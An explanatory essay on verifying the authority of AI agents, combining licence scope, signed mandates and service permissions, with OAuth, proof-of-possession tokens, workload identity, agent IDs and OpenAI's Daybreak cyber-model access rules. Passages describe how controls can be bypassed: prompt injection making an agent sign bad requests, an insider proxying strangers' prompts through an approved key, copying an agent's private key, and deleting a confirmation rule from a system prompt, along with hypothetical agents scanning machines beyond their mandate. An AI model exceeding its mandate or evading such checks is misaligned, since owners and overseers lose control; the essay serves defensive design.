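# Verified Mandates for AI Agents and the Detection of Out-of-Scope Use of Licensed Models

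## The parties, the three permissions and the path of a request

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A chatbot can explain how to check a server for weaknesses, while an agent that uses the same model can run the check, read the result and choose what to try next. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, buy goods and test their own security. An agent's authority always comes from someone else, so anyone who receives a request from an agent has reason to ask whose authority it is acting on and what that authority covers.

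Ordinary software raises the same question in an easier form. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online login, points out that a button click or a completed form is a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent's software has to derive the task from loose instructions in text, speech or images, and the model then chooses steps that nobody spelled out. The permissions therefore have to cover actions that nobody can list beforehand.

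The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The provider is the company that runs the language model and licenses access to it. The service is the website, tool or system on which the agent acts, and its owner decides what callers may do there. The agent is software that either the principal or a separate firm operates.

One invented example is used throughout. A company holds a licence for a cybersecurity model that the provider releases only to approved customers, much as OpenAI does in its Daybreak programme. The licence permits use on the company's own systems. The company mandates an agent to scan two test machines, test-a and test-b, for known weaknesses. The agent may run at most 200 scans in total, within 48 hours. A scan looks for signs of a weakness, while an exploit test tries to use the weakness, which shows whether an attacker could break in but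 may damage the machine. A person at the company must confirm each exploit test before it runs.

### One task, two kinds of request

An agent works in a loop. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop step by step. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In the example, an engineer enters the job. The agent's software sends the model the job and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a proposed call to run the scanning tool against test-a. The software sends the call to the tool, receives a list of findings, and adds them to its next message to the model. The loop repeats until the job is complete.

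Messages to the model are called model requests, and messages to tools and services are called action requests. The request path is all the points that either kind of request passes through, and the parties along it see very different things.

According to OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the customer's application sends the provider the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output so that the model can continue. The provider can therefore read the plan and the reported result, but it does not receive the action request, because the customer's application runs the code. That application could replace test-a with another machine, run the call twice or return an invented result, and the model requests alone might still look normal. Oracle's *Function Tools in OCI Generative AI* contrasts functions that the customer executes with tools on the provider's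 platform. When the provider hosts the tool, it can also record the call that was actually sent.

The service's owner sees nearly the opposite. The scanning tool receives an operation, a target and a credential, which is data a party presents to prove a claim about itself. It normally doesn't receive the engineer's instruction or the model's output, and a plain scan request doesn't identify the model that proposed it. The owner may not know that an agent is involved, because agents often act indistinguishably from their users, as South complains.

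Only the agent's software handles both kinds of request, so its operator is best placed to compare what the model proposed with what the agent did. But outsiders have more reason to doubt the operator's records than any other party's. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident logs of the agent, the person or system it represents, the resource, the requested action and the decision. They also recommend matching events across agents, tools and models. This is feasible inside one company, but doing it across a provider, a customer and an outside service requires three organisations to share logs they may prefer to keep private.

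A model request can also disclose information to the model's provider. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, and that a hosted processor receives whatever inputs the agent sends. The engineer may be entitled to read the configuration of test-a but not to send it to the provider.

### Three permissions and the rule that joins them

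The licence scope is the set of users, purposes, clients (the software that makes the requests) and conditions for which the provider permits use of the model. The mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the principal authorises the agent to do, within what limits and until when. The service permission is what the owner of a service allows a caller to do there.

An action is in scope only if all three cover it. Let *L* be the set of actions for which the licence permits use of the model, *M* the set that the mandate authorises, and *S* the set that the service's owner allows. Then an action *a* is in scope exactly when

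*a* ∈ *L* ∩ *M* ∩ *S*.

Anything else is a scope violation, even if two of the three permissions cover it. For example, suppose the provider has approved one company account for the restricted model. Suppose also that the team in charge of the company's machines lets the security department scan and test them at any time except during the nightly backup.

| Action, within the 48 hours | Licence | Mandate | Service permission |
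|---|---|---|---|
| Fortieth scan of test-a, in the afternoon | yes | yes | yes |
| The same scan, but the agent's software calls the model from an unapproved account | no | yes | yes |
| Scan of the company's payroll server | yes | no | yes |
| Exploit test on test-b that nobody has confirmed | yes | no | yes |
| Scan of test-b during the nightly backup | yes | yes | no |

Only the afternoon scan from the approved account is in scope. Scanning the payroll server is a violation because nobody gave the agent that job, even though the agent uses the model lawfully and the company owns the server.

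Work on agent authorisation can leave out the licence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges authority in five layers, from the human user through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool endpoint, with no separate layer for the model's provider. Kasselman and colleagues treat the model as another protected resource. The model's side, like the tools, authenticates the agent and determines whether it may have access. On that view, a licence is simply a service permission for the model, which leaves out part of what a restricted licence covers. The owner of a scanning tool can usually limit the rules to what callers do with the tool, but the model provider's licence also governs what the customer does with the model's answers on machines the provider has no access to.

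A second rule is that a principal cannot grant authority it lacks. If *P* is the set of actions that the principal may perform or authorise, a mandate has force only within *P*, even if its text covers more. Suppose a supplier's server is on the same network as test-a, and a director of the company signs a mandate that names that server. Although the signature is genuine and the mandate is well formed, the agent has no authority to scan the server, because the director had no authority to permit the scan.

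*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) defends the underlying idea by arguing from the law of agency that when someone exercises an entitlement through a delegate, the entitlement remains hers and only the manner of exercise changes. The limits that bind her therefore bind the agent too. The essay also infers a strong presumption against services blocking such agents, but that inference needs more caution. An owner who lets an engineer run two scans a week may fairly object if the engineer's agent runs 200 in two days. If the owner never wrote down a limit because no human would have come near it, the principle that the agent inherits the engineer's limits gives little guidance.

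*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) implements the rule in software. In its design, an agent functions only with a user's delegation, and a request must pass both the checks on that delegation and the organisation's existing access rules. Without the second check, an agent becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. For example, a trainee with no right to scan the payroll server could ask for the scan from an agent whose credential opens every machine on the network, and the server would receive a valid credential.

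### Signatures, access tokens and OAuth

A digital signature lets the recipient of a mandate check that it came from the principal and that nobody has altered it since. The signer has two very large matching numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software computes the signature from the private key and the text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature and text belong together. If somebody changes "200 scans" to "2000 scans", the check fails. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the private key signed this exact text. It doesn't show that the signer had the right to do so, as the director's mandate for the supplier's server illustrates.

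An access token is a credential that an agent presents with a request to show what access it has obtained. Agents usually obtain one through OAuth, a framework that lets a person give a program access to an account or a tool without sharing her password. In the example, the agent's software directs the engineer to an authorisation server, which could be part of the company's login system. She logs in and approves access to the scanning tool, and the server returns a code to the agent's software. The software proves its identity to the server, exchanges the code for an access token, and attaches the token to its action requests.

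Many access tokens are short signed records. Kasselman and colleagues describe the main fields, which separately identify the agent, the user or system it represents, the intended recipient and the scope of access. Other tokens are opaque strings whose meaning the service has to look up at the authorisation server. Separate fields for agent and user matter because, as South stresses, authenticating the software and authenticating the person are different tasks. If the agent logged in with the engineer's password, the scanning tool's owner would see only the engineer.

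A token may carry much less than the principal decided. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, while the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential correctly but cannot enforce the limits on recipient and content, because it never received them. Similarly, a scanning tool that received a token with the scope "scan" and no host names could not enforce the principal's limits on which hosts to scan.

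Tokens also differ in whether a thief can use them. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. The fixed API keys that many programs use to call online services are also bearer credentials, and Kasselman and colleagues reject them for agents because they convey no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. A key-bound token works only together with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies one such method. For each request, the client signs a fresh proof that contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the token. The server checks the signature with the public key to which the authorisation server bound the token.

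The method does less than its name might suggest. Fett and colleagues state that a valid proof is not enough on its own to decide whether to grant access. The proof also does not cover the body of the request, where a scanning tool might well expect the name of the target. The standard relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body's integrity. Hostile code inside the client can use the key just as the client does. The same should hold for an agent misled by a planted instruction, because its software will sign the bad request too.

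Planted instructions of this kind, hidden in a web page or a tool's output, are called prompt injection. Because of them, Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model any access to credentials. The surrounding software should hold the keys and tokens, so that no text can cause the model to disclose them. Kasselman and colleagues' draft is not yet a standard, but an IETF working group has adopted it and continues it under another name.

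### Where someone decides and where someone enforces

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation determines whether the sender may have what it requests. An enforcement point carries out that decision by letting the request through, holding it or blocking it, though a different component can make the decision. The enforcement point can also let the request through with a flag, which marks the request or session as possibly out of scope and in need of review.

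Authorisation involves two decisions made at different times. The authorisation server decides whether to issue a token, perhaps hours before the agent knows what it will do. When the agent later attempts a particular scan, somebody must decide whether the token covers it. This distinction resolves much of the apparent disagreement about where the decision belongs. South recommends that services leave it to a dedicated authorisation server, so that a company can manage its rules in one place, while Ibrahim and Li hold that under OAuth the service that receives the token makes the actual decision. Surapani and colleagues emphasise the later decision and want a check at every tool call, instead of broad trust in a credential from the start of the session.

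An enforcement point can act only on what passes through it. The provider can refuse a model request from an unapproved account, but it cannot stop a scan that the agent's software sends straight to the network. The company can place an enforcement point on the agent's outbound connection and compare each target with the mandate, which works as long as the agent has no other route to the network. The team that runs test-b can refuse scans during the backup but will usually know nothing about the licence.

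Two conditions in the example depend on more than the request itself, namely the confirmation before an exploit test and the limit of 200 scans. For the confirmation, Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to issue a verifiable grant, for instance after the engineer approves a message on her phone. They do not count a click in the agent's own window as authorisation. For the limit, Zhou and Zhang show in a similar case that two purchasing agents sharing permission to buy one item can each respect their own limit but together exceed the principal's. Two copies of the scanning agent, each with a valid token and its own count, could likewise run 400 scans unless some component keeps a common count and reserves each scan before it starts.

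## What a model licence covers and how a request shows it

Of the three permissions, only the licence comes from the company that runs the model. An engineer checking whether attackers could use a flaw in test-a may need the same working exploit as someone planning to break into test-a. The provider often can't tell from the request alone which of them is asking. To deal with this, OpenAI vets customers through its Daybreak programme and gives those it approves "reduced refusals", meaning its models help with security work they would otherwise decline.

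Customers reach OpenAI's models in two main ways. People sign in to ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, often through a workspace that their employer manages. Software sends requests through an API, under an account that OpenAI calls an organisation. An organisation can contain several projects, and each API key belongs to one of them. The scanning agent in the example would normally use the API.

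In June 2026, when the scheme was still called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced two tiers of access, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the current rules, under which a company can usually confine Daybreak to one internal project inside a larger organisation. The provider can then learn more about a request from that project's key than from the key of an account that also runs a shopping assistant, but only if the company keeps other work out of the project.

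### Approval and the identity check

A company first fills in an intake form with its identity and the work it plans to do. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then emails the company's contact to check the business. OpenAI next reviews the company's eligibility and suitability. The approval specifies the users, the workspace or API organisation, the models and the products. A purchase or a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

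OpenAI has a separate route for individuals, who must be at least 18, hold a paid plan, turn on stricter account security and register a physical security key before they can verify their identity. The device holds a private key that its owner can't copy to another device. During registration, it supplies signed information about its hardware model, which OpenAI must be able to verify. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. A user who later turns off the stricter security can lose approval and would then have to repeat the identity check.

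OpenAI completes these checks on the account before the agent sends anything, so any mistake in them affects every later request. For example, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. Until OpenAI withdrew access, requests from those accounts carried genuine credentials, even though the approval behind them came from a faulty process.

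### Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general-purpose models for work such as sorting vulnerability reports, reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and controlled vulnerability research, and it gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. OpenAI reserves Red for approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions. The company in the example could do much of its ordinary defensive work under Blue, but the exploit tests on test-a and test-b fall under Red.

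All Red organisations are eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives some idea of why. OpenAI told reporters in November 2026 that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Under its own safety framework, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity and GPT-5.6 Cyber "High". It planned to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks, but still required the separate approval at the end of November.

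The boundary between the tiers can change within days. According to OpenAI, on 21 November 2026 a Blue user of the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra got the standard safeguards, whatever other approvals her company had. By 30 November, OpenAI allowed reduced refusals for the same user and model if her workspace or API organisation also had Red approval. A company that copies the licence rules into its own software, to stop its agents from making requests the licence doesn't cover, will therefore have to keep that copy up to date.

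### From the project to the single request

Approval alone doesn't change how the models respond. All Daybreak controls are off by default, and an owner of the API organisation has to enable the right tier for a particular project. OpenAI excludes the default project, and owning only the project isn't enough to change the setting. The change can take about 15 minutes to take effect. Enabling the API project does nothing for ChatGPT and Codex users, who depend on a separate control that the workspace's owner sets for chosen roles.

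The agent's software then has to identify the approved access in each request. Suppose the company has approval for GPT-6 Cyber and the engineer has confirmed an exploit test on test-b. To get the model's help with the test, the software sends a request to the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for this purpose. It attaches a key from the enabled project, gives `gpt-6-cyber` as the model and sets `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_red`. The field can also be set to `daybreak_blue` or `standard`. Both the model and the field have to match what OpenAI has granted, because choosing `daybreak_red` doesn't switch the request to a more capable model and naming that model doesn't supply the approval.

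To use GPT-6 Cyber, the company must also, by default, give OpenAI a list of the IP addresses (numerical network addresses) from which its requests will come. This removes the easiest way of abusing a stolen key, because a thief who copies the project's key and uses it from home will be using an address that isn't on the list. The list doesn't stop a thief who has got inside the company's network, and it doesn't distinguish the scanning agent from other programs that send requests through the same address.

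Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard refusals to a request that omits the Daybreak field. With earlier models, such a request defaulted to the highest Daybreak tier available, so an agent that called GPT-5.6 Sol from a project with Blue enabled would get reduced refusals even if its developer didn't know the field existed.

The newer default suits agents better because someone has to ask for the relaxed treatment. Under the older one, a program that used the security project to summarise meeting notes was treated the same as one that analysed malware, and nothing in the request showed that anyone had wanted this. But a developer may have written `daybreak_red` into a configuration file months ago, and then every request will contain the value, including requests for tasks unrelated to security. The field is decent evidence of a choice only where the software sets it separately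 for each task.

Other routes have their own rules. GPT-6.1 Terra always gets standard safeguards through Chat Completions, another of OpenAI's interfaces. In the current Codex app, Daybreak is off by default and a person must switch it on. Customers using Amazon's Bedrock service use a different identifier for each tier. OpenAI lists `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol` for Blue and `openai.gpt-5.6-cyber` for Red. A rule that checks only for the Daybreak field would miss these requests.

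A company can't reliably find out what its licence covers by watching how the model responds. OpenAI suggests a test in which the user asks for a local demonstration of a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. A refusal may mean that the approval is missing, but it may equally come from an old key, the wrong model name or a safeguard that applies to approved customers too. OpenAI also warns that an ordinary answer from GPT-6.1 Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. An agent therefore can't infer from the model's help that the licence allows the task.

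### The participant addendum

The technical settings implement only part of the licence. The rest is in a contract, the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, whose August 2026 text keeps the programme's older name. OpenAI grants access only so that the customer's own personnel can pursue "Approved Use Cases", meaning legitimate, defensive and authorised security purposes. The customer may analyse malware or plan a simulated attack, but may not target live systems without authorisation or use the model for activities such as unauthorised access, credential theft or denial-of-service attacks.

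OpenAI words the rule against cyber abuse slightly differently for Daybreak users generally. The rule includes activities that could serve attack or defence when someone carries them out "in excess of granted authorization". In the example, a scan of the payroll server broke only the mandate. Under OpenAI's wording, it arguably breaks the licence too, because the company had not authorised the agent to scan that machine. OpenAI doesn't say whether an owner's instructions to its own agent count as "granted authorization". If they do, the licence scope *L* shrinks whenever the principal narrows the mandate, and the provider would need to see the mandate to know what its licence permits.

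The addendum also defines "Approved Access Credentials", which in the August text are the organisation ID, the API keys and the IDs of specific end users that OpenAI has approved. These identify the customer and some of its people, but not a particular agent. If the scanning agent and a code-review agent use the same key, OpenAI receives the same credential from both.

OpenAI's technical guidance from November, *Cybersecurity checks*, is more specific but does not close this gap. It ties a Blue approval to an authorised "person or service", together with the organisation, project, model and product. An agent could presumably be such a service, but it would still present a key from the project, and any other program with that key would look the same. A customer could create a separate key for each agent, but OpenAI would then have to rely on the customer to say which agent holds which key.

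The same guidance describes a field called `safety_identifier`, where the customer can put a distinct label for each end user. If OpenAI detects suspicious activity in unlabelled requests, it may suspend the whole organisation, but with labels it may be able to suspend only the user concerned. Nothing obvious prevents a customer from labelling agents this way too. The label helps OpenAI sort requests but doesn't prove who or what sent them, because the customer's own software writes it.

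Under the addendum, a customer may not share its credentials with third parties, and it may not share or sell access to the capabilities without OpenAI's prior written consent. The contract explicitly bans "resale, proxying, embedding" only in the extra terms for government customers, but OpenAI excludes all three for Daybreak customers in general, along with downstream access for third parties. Proxying means forwarding other people's requests through one's own account, and embedding means building the model into a product. If the company in the example hired another firm to operate the scanning agent and gave that firm its API key, it would be sharing a credential with a third party, even though every scan was for the company's own benefit.

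OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme lets security firms use its models in services for outside clients. The firm's trained staff operate the models, and the client receives the result. Partners can also launch products that embed the models. Two firms could therefore send nearly identical requests on behalf of the same client, and only one might be in scope because their agreements with OpenAI differ.

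Since OpenAI cannot observe much of this, it puts the risk on the customer. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials, whichever person or agent caused it, and must immediately report any unauthorised use it reasonably suspects. If a use of the credentials breaks the addendum and a third party has a claim, the customer covers OpenAI's costs without the usual limits on liability, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI may also suspend access without a refund. These terms give a company good reason to supervise its agents, but they mostly take effect after the harm is done, and they deter only customers who have something to lose.

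### Which clauses a request can settle

The table sorts the main clauses by the evidence needed to check compliance. "Request" means the provider can compare the clause with something the agent's software sends it. "Outside evidence" means somebody has to get the relevant fact from another source. "Purpose" means compliance depends on what the customer is trying to do, which a request may suggest but not prove.

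| Licence clause | Evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the approved organisation and project | Request | The API key, which belongs to one project |
| Use only approved models and tiers | Request | The model name and the Daybreak setting, compared with the approval |
| Call GPT-6 Cyber only from listed addresses | Request | The address from which the connection comes |
| Give access only to personnel who need it | Request in part, then outside evidence | A user ID, if there is one, and the company's staff records |
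| Keep the intake information true and current | Outside evidence | Company records and checks on the business |
| Do not share, resell or proxy access | Outside evidence | Contracts, payments and the true origin of the prompts |
| Test only systems that you own or have permission to test | Outside evidence | Ownership records or the owner's written permission |
| Keep Daybreak out of customer-facing products | Outside evidence | How the customer's product works and who uses it |
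| Do only legitimate, defensive work | Purpose | What the customer intends and does with the answers |
| Support only the approved government mission (government customers) | Purpose | The mission's terms and the use of the results |

OpenAI can check a request against the clauses at the top using its own records, because it created the key, approved the model and holds the list of addresses. It can make the comparison in a fraction of a second, without understanding the prompt, and refuse any request that doesn't match.

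Proxying is harder to detect than it looks. An employee could set up a small server inside the company's network that accepts prompts from paying strangers and forwards each one with the company's key, the right model name and the right Daybreak setting. The requests come from an address on the list, so they pass every check in the first three rows. Many companies route legitimate traffic through the same kind of gateway, and the fields OpenAI checks look the same in both cases. The strangers' prompts might raise suspicion if they differ from the company's usual work, but a stranger who, like the company, asks about vulnerable servers wouldn't stand out much.

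It is also hard to establish from a model request who owns the target computer. The request may contain the name test-a, a network address and the sentence "we own this machine", but the customer's software wrote all of it. Even an accurate name doesn't tell OpenAI who owns the computer, and an internal address such as 10.0.0.5 can exist on thousands of separate networks. The customer could supply a signed statement from the owner, which is roughly what a mandate would contain, but Daybreak's documented request settings include no place for one. OpenAI says the programme governs access to the models and doesn't configure the customer's tools, environment or scope of engagement. The programme leaves the customer to compare each proposed action with what the owner has authorised.

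The Daybreak field roughly records a request's declared purpose. A customer who marks a request `daybreak_red` declares that it is part of advanced, authorised security work. But an attacker inside an approved company would set the same value. The declaration is useful mainly for helping to catch honest customers' misdirected requests and for holding dishonest customers to what they claimed.

### Selected customers and downloadable models

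Anthropic has also restricted a model to customers it selects. gdgtme's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber for cybersecurity teams* compares the two companies' offers at the time of an earlier OpenAI model. It describes Claude Mythos Preview as available only to approved organisations through the Project Glasswing programme, whereas OpenAI's programme also admitted individual researchers. This affects verification somewhat, because a provider can examine an organisation's legal identity, staff and contracts, while an individual may have little beyond an identity document and an account. In both programmes the model runs on systems controlled by the provider or a cloud company working with it, so one of them can still refuse a request.

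Under an open-weight licence, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Such licences can still restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. It also requires companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get a separate licence. Meta could check a large company's size from public figures, but it couldn't check what someone uses the model for on a private server, because those requests don't reach Meta.

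The "request" rows of the table don't apply to the licensor of a downloaded model, because it receives no requests. It has no key to look up, no address to compare and no request field to check against a rule. A cloud company that hosts the model for others does receive requests and can enforce its own terms, but a user who dislikes those terms can run the weights elsewhere. If the licensor learns of a violation, perhaps from a public product or a court case, it can end the licence and sue, but the downloaded copy will keep working.

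Some security researchers use this contrast to criticise Daybreak. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports their complaint that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is serious because these attackers don't have to fill in an intake form or wait for approval, while defenders do, and the model may still refuse their requests afterwards.

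The strength of the complaint depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of open-weight ones. If an open-weight model can find and exploit nearly the same flaws, the licence mostly slows defenders down. If GPT-6 Cyber can do things that no open-weight model can, the licence keeps those abilities from attackers who can neither pass the checks nor steal an approved account, which may justify some inconvenience to defenders. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms its own GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, but that comparison doesn't measure its lead over open-weight models.

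If the company in the example switched to an open-weight model, the mandate and the service permission would not change. The licence would still bind the company, but only the company could compare its model requests with the licence's terms.

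## What verifying an agent's identity proves

OpenAI can tell from an API key which project sent a model request. The team that runs test-b never sees that key, so it needs another way to learn what is asking to scan its machine. One option is to give the agent an identity that the team can check, but "identity" can refer to several things.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the delegated role. In the example, the model is GPT-6 Cyber. The configured agent is the scanning software with its tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The process is the copy of that software running on one server this afternoon. The delegated role is the authority to run up to 200 scans for the company.

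| Identity | Credential or record | Who vouches for it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model card, or a hash of the weights | The developer | That this model produced a particular answer |
| Configured agent | Agent card, or a hash of the system prompt | Usually the operator alone | That the agent has this configuration now |
| Running process | Short-lived certificate or token | The identity server of the organisation that runs the machines | What the process will do next |
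| Delegated role | Access token that names the user and the agent | The authorisation server, after the principal approves | That a particular action is what the principal wanted |

Verifying one identity does little to verify the others. The scanning tool could verify the process perfectly even if the process calls a different model. A model card describes a model's training and test results, but it doesn't show that the model running is the one described. A hash of the weights identifies a model more strictly, but only someone who has the weights can compute it. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-6 Cyber private, so its customers have to rely on a name in a request field.

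Otsuka and colleagues also point out that the delegated role is an odd item on the list, because a model, an agent or a process can each carry delegated authority. How that authority passes between agents is a separate problem from establishing who holds it.

### How a process gets its credential

A program normally needs a secret to prove its identity, and somebody has to deliver the first secret safely. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, avoids this problem by having other software examine the program. SPIFFE and its reference implementation, SPIRE, call a running program a "workload".

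An administrator first registers the scanning agent with a SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name, such as `spiffe://company.example/scanner`, with selectors, which are properties the process must have. One selector might be the user account the process runs under, and another might be the hash of its container image, the packaged file from which the software starts.

SPIRE also runs a helper program on each machine. The helper is officially called the SPIRE Agent, but it contains no language model. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the server and the helper first establish which machine the helper is on. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes this as node-level verification and adds a second check at the process level.

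The second check starts when the scanning agent opens a local connection to the helper. The agent's process presents no credential at this point, according to a technical guide from the certificate vendor Evertrust. The operating system's kernel identifies the process, and the helper looks up its account, container image and similar facts. If these match the selectors, the process is entitled to the registered name, and the server signs a short-lived identity document that the helper can then give to the process.

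The result is only as specific as the selectors. If the administrator registered only a user account, any program running under that account would receive the scanner's identity. Adding the hash of the container image excludes most of those programs. The check also depends on the kernel, so an intruder who controls the machine's operating system can probably obtain the identity anyway.

### A fresh signature for each request

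The identity document can be a certificate for mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove who they are. Otsuka and colleagues note that relying on the connection alone has a weakness. If the agent's request passes through a gateway that opens its own connection to test-b, the team at the far end sees the gateway's certificate, not the agent's.

WIMSE, an IETF working group on the identity of running software, is developing credentials that can travel with a request. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines a certificate for connections and a Workload Identity Token for individual messages. The token binds a program's name to a public key. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies how the program proves that it holds the matching private key.

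WIMSE, like DPoP, has the agent's software sign a fresh proof for each request, but it binds the key to the program's identity instead of to an access token. The recipient checks the issuer's signature on the identity token, then uses the public key in that token to check the proof. Both WIMSE documents are still drafts.

This works well inside a company, where the scanning tool already trusts the server that issues identities. A public website has no such relationship with the thousands of operators whose agents might visit it. Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, therefore uses internet domains as the starting point:

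1. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory on its own domain.
2. The agent's software signs selected parts of each web request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the period in which the signature is valid.
3. A header in the request gives the location of the directory.
4. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Verification proves that a request came from someone who holds a key belonging to a particular domain, but not whom the agent is working for or which model it uses. Anyone can register a domain and publish keys there, so site owners still have to decide which operators they trust. Even so, South regards robust authentication of web agents as necessary for keeping the web open. Agents that operate a browser bypass the controls companies have built into their APIs, and without authentication, site owners may respond by locking everyone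 out.

### What operators declare about their own agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies find and call each other. Google created it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Each operator publishes an agent card, a structured text file that gives the agent's name, address and skills and specifies how callers must authenticate. The operator may also sign the card.

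The signature protects the card from alteration, but the claims in it come from the operator. Suppose the operator of the scanning agent writes in its card that it uses GPT-6 Cyber and asks a person before each exploit test. A valid signature shows that the operator made those claims, which may be useful evidence if they prove false. Otsuka and colleagues stress that no third party vouches for the claims in an agent card about the model or its behaviour. SPIRE's server, by contrast, issues an identity after other software has examined the process.

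In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID that works like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the record of one particular aircraft. Each ID would identify an instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. It would consist of a unique identifier and attributes, meaning any information that might help somebody decide how to deal with the instance. For a first version, they suggest links to the system's documentation and to a database of incidents, along with the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

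Chan and colleagues illustrate the last attribute with scam calls. In their example, a user starts an agent that creates sub-agents at several companies and has each one phone victims. If the telephone service requires an ID from every caller, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. They concede that investigators might reach the same user by tracing network addresses, though more slowly. Scammers could also use companies that issue no IDs, or run the agents themselves.

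The session is often a better unit to identify than the process. If a company runs one process for fifty engineers, the process identity doesn't show whose session went wrong. But identifying sessions requires somebody to notice when a new instance begins, and a user can paste an old conversation into a fresh session, which loses the link between the two.

Chan and colleagues set out four conditions for trusting an ID. The recipient must have the same ID that its author created, the claimed author must be the real one, the ID must belong to the instance using it, and the recipient must trust the author. Encryption and signatures deal well with the first two. The third is harder because an attacker could attach someone else's genuine ID to their own instance. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each output, much as some image tools attach signed records of an image's origin.

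Meeting all four conditions doesn't make the attributes accurate. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so an ID linking to the card would have been genuine but out of date. They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which builds on their proposal, repeats the warning that IDs could be stolen.

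### How many companies identify their agents

Most of the figures in circulation come from firms that sell related products. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Both numbers come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing API and agent traffic. It is also the source of the claim that companies monitor or secure only 47.1% of their agents on average, despite 82% confidence in their ability to govern them.

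Another popular figure is that machine identities outnumber human ones by 144 to 1. It comes from a 2025 analysis of 27 million identities by Entro Security, which sells tools for managing machine credentials. The count includes the keys and accounts of ordinary programs, so it is a poor guide to the number of AI agents.

The figures may be right despite the sponsors' interest, and widespread use of shared keys is quite plausible. But a vendor's respondents may differ from companies in general, and an answer to "do you treat agents as independent identities?" depends on what the respondent thinks that means. Otsuka and colleagues also cite some direct evidence of use, a 2025 conference talk in which the payments company Block described running SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

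### Two copies with one key

Suppose an engineer copies the scanning agent's files, including its private key, to a second server. Both copies can now sign valid requests, and a service that checks the signatures identifies both as the same agent. The result would be the same if an attacker had made the second copy.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people, so that copying the agent's files would not copy its keys. Two programs on the original machine might still both get signatures from the device, depending on how carefully the surrounding software controls access to it. Otsuka and colleagues also doubt that hardware alone can establish uniqueness, because an operator can set up the same protected environment on many machines.

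Companies often legitimately run several copies of a program to share the work. SPIRE gives the same name to every copy that matches the selectors, though each can have its own key. The scanning tool can use this kind of identity to determine which software is calling but not how many copies exist, so the identity can't replace a shared count of scans.

### A changed system prompt

In the next test, somebody deletes the sentence in the system prompt that tells the agent to wait for confirmation before an exploit test. If the prompt is part of the container image, the deletion changes the image's hash, and SPIRE will refuse to give the process its usual identity, provided the selectors include the image's hash. If the software loads the prompt from a database after it starts, SPIRE won't detect the change.

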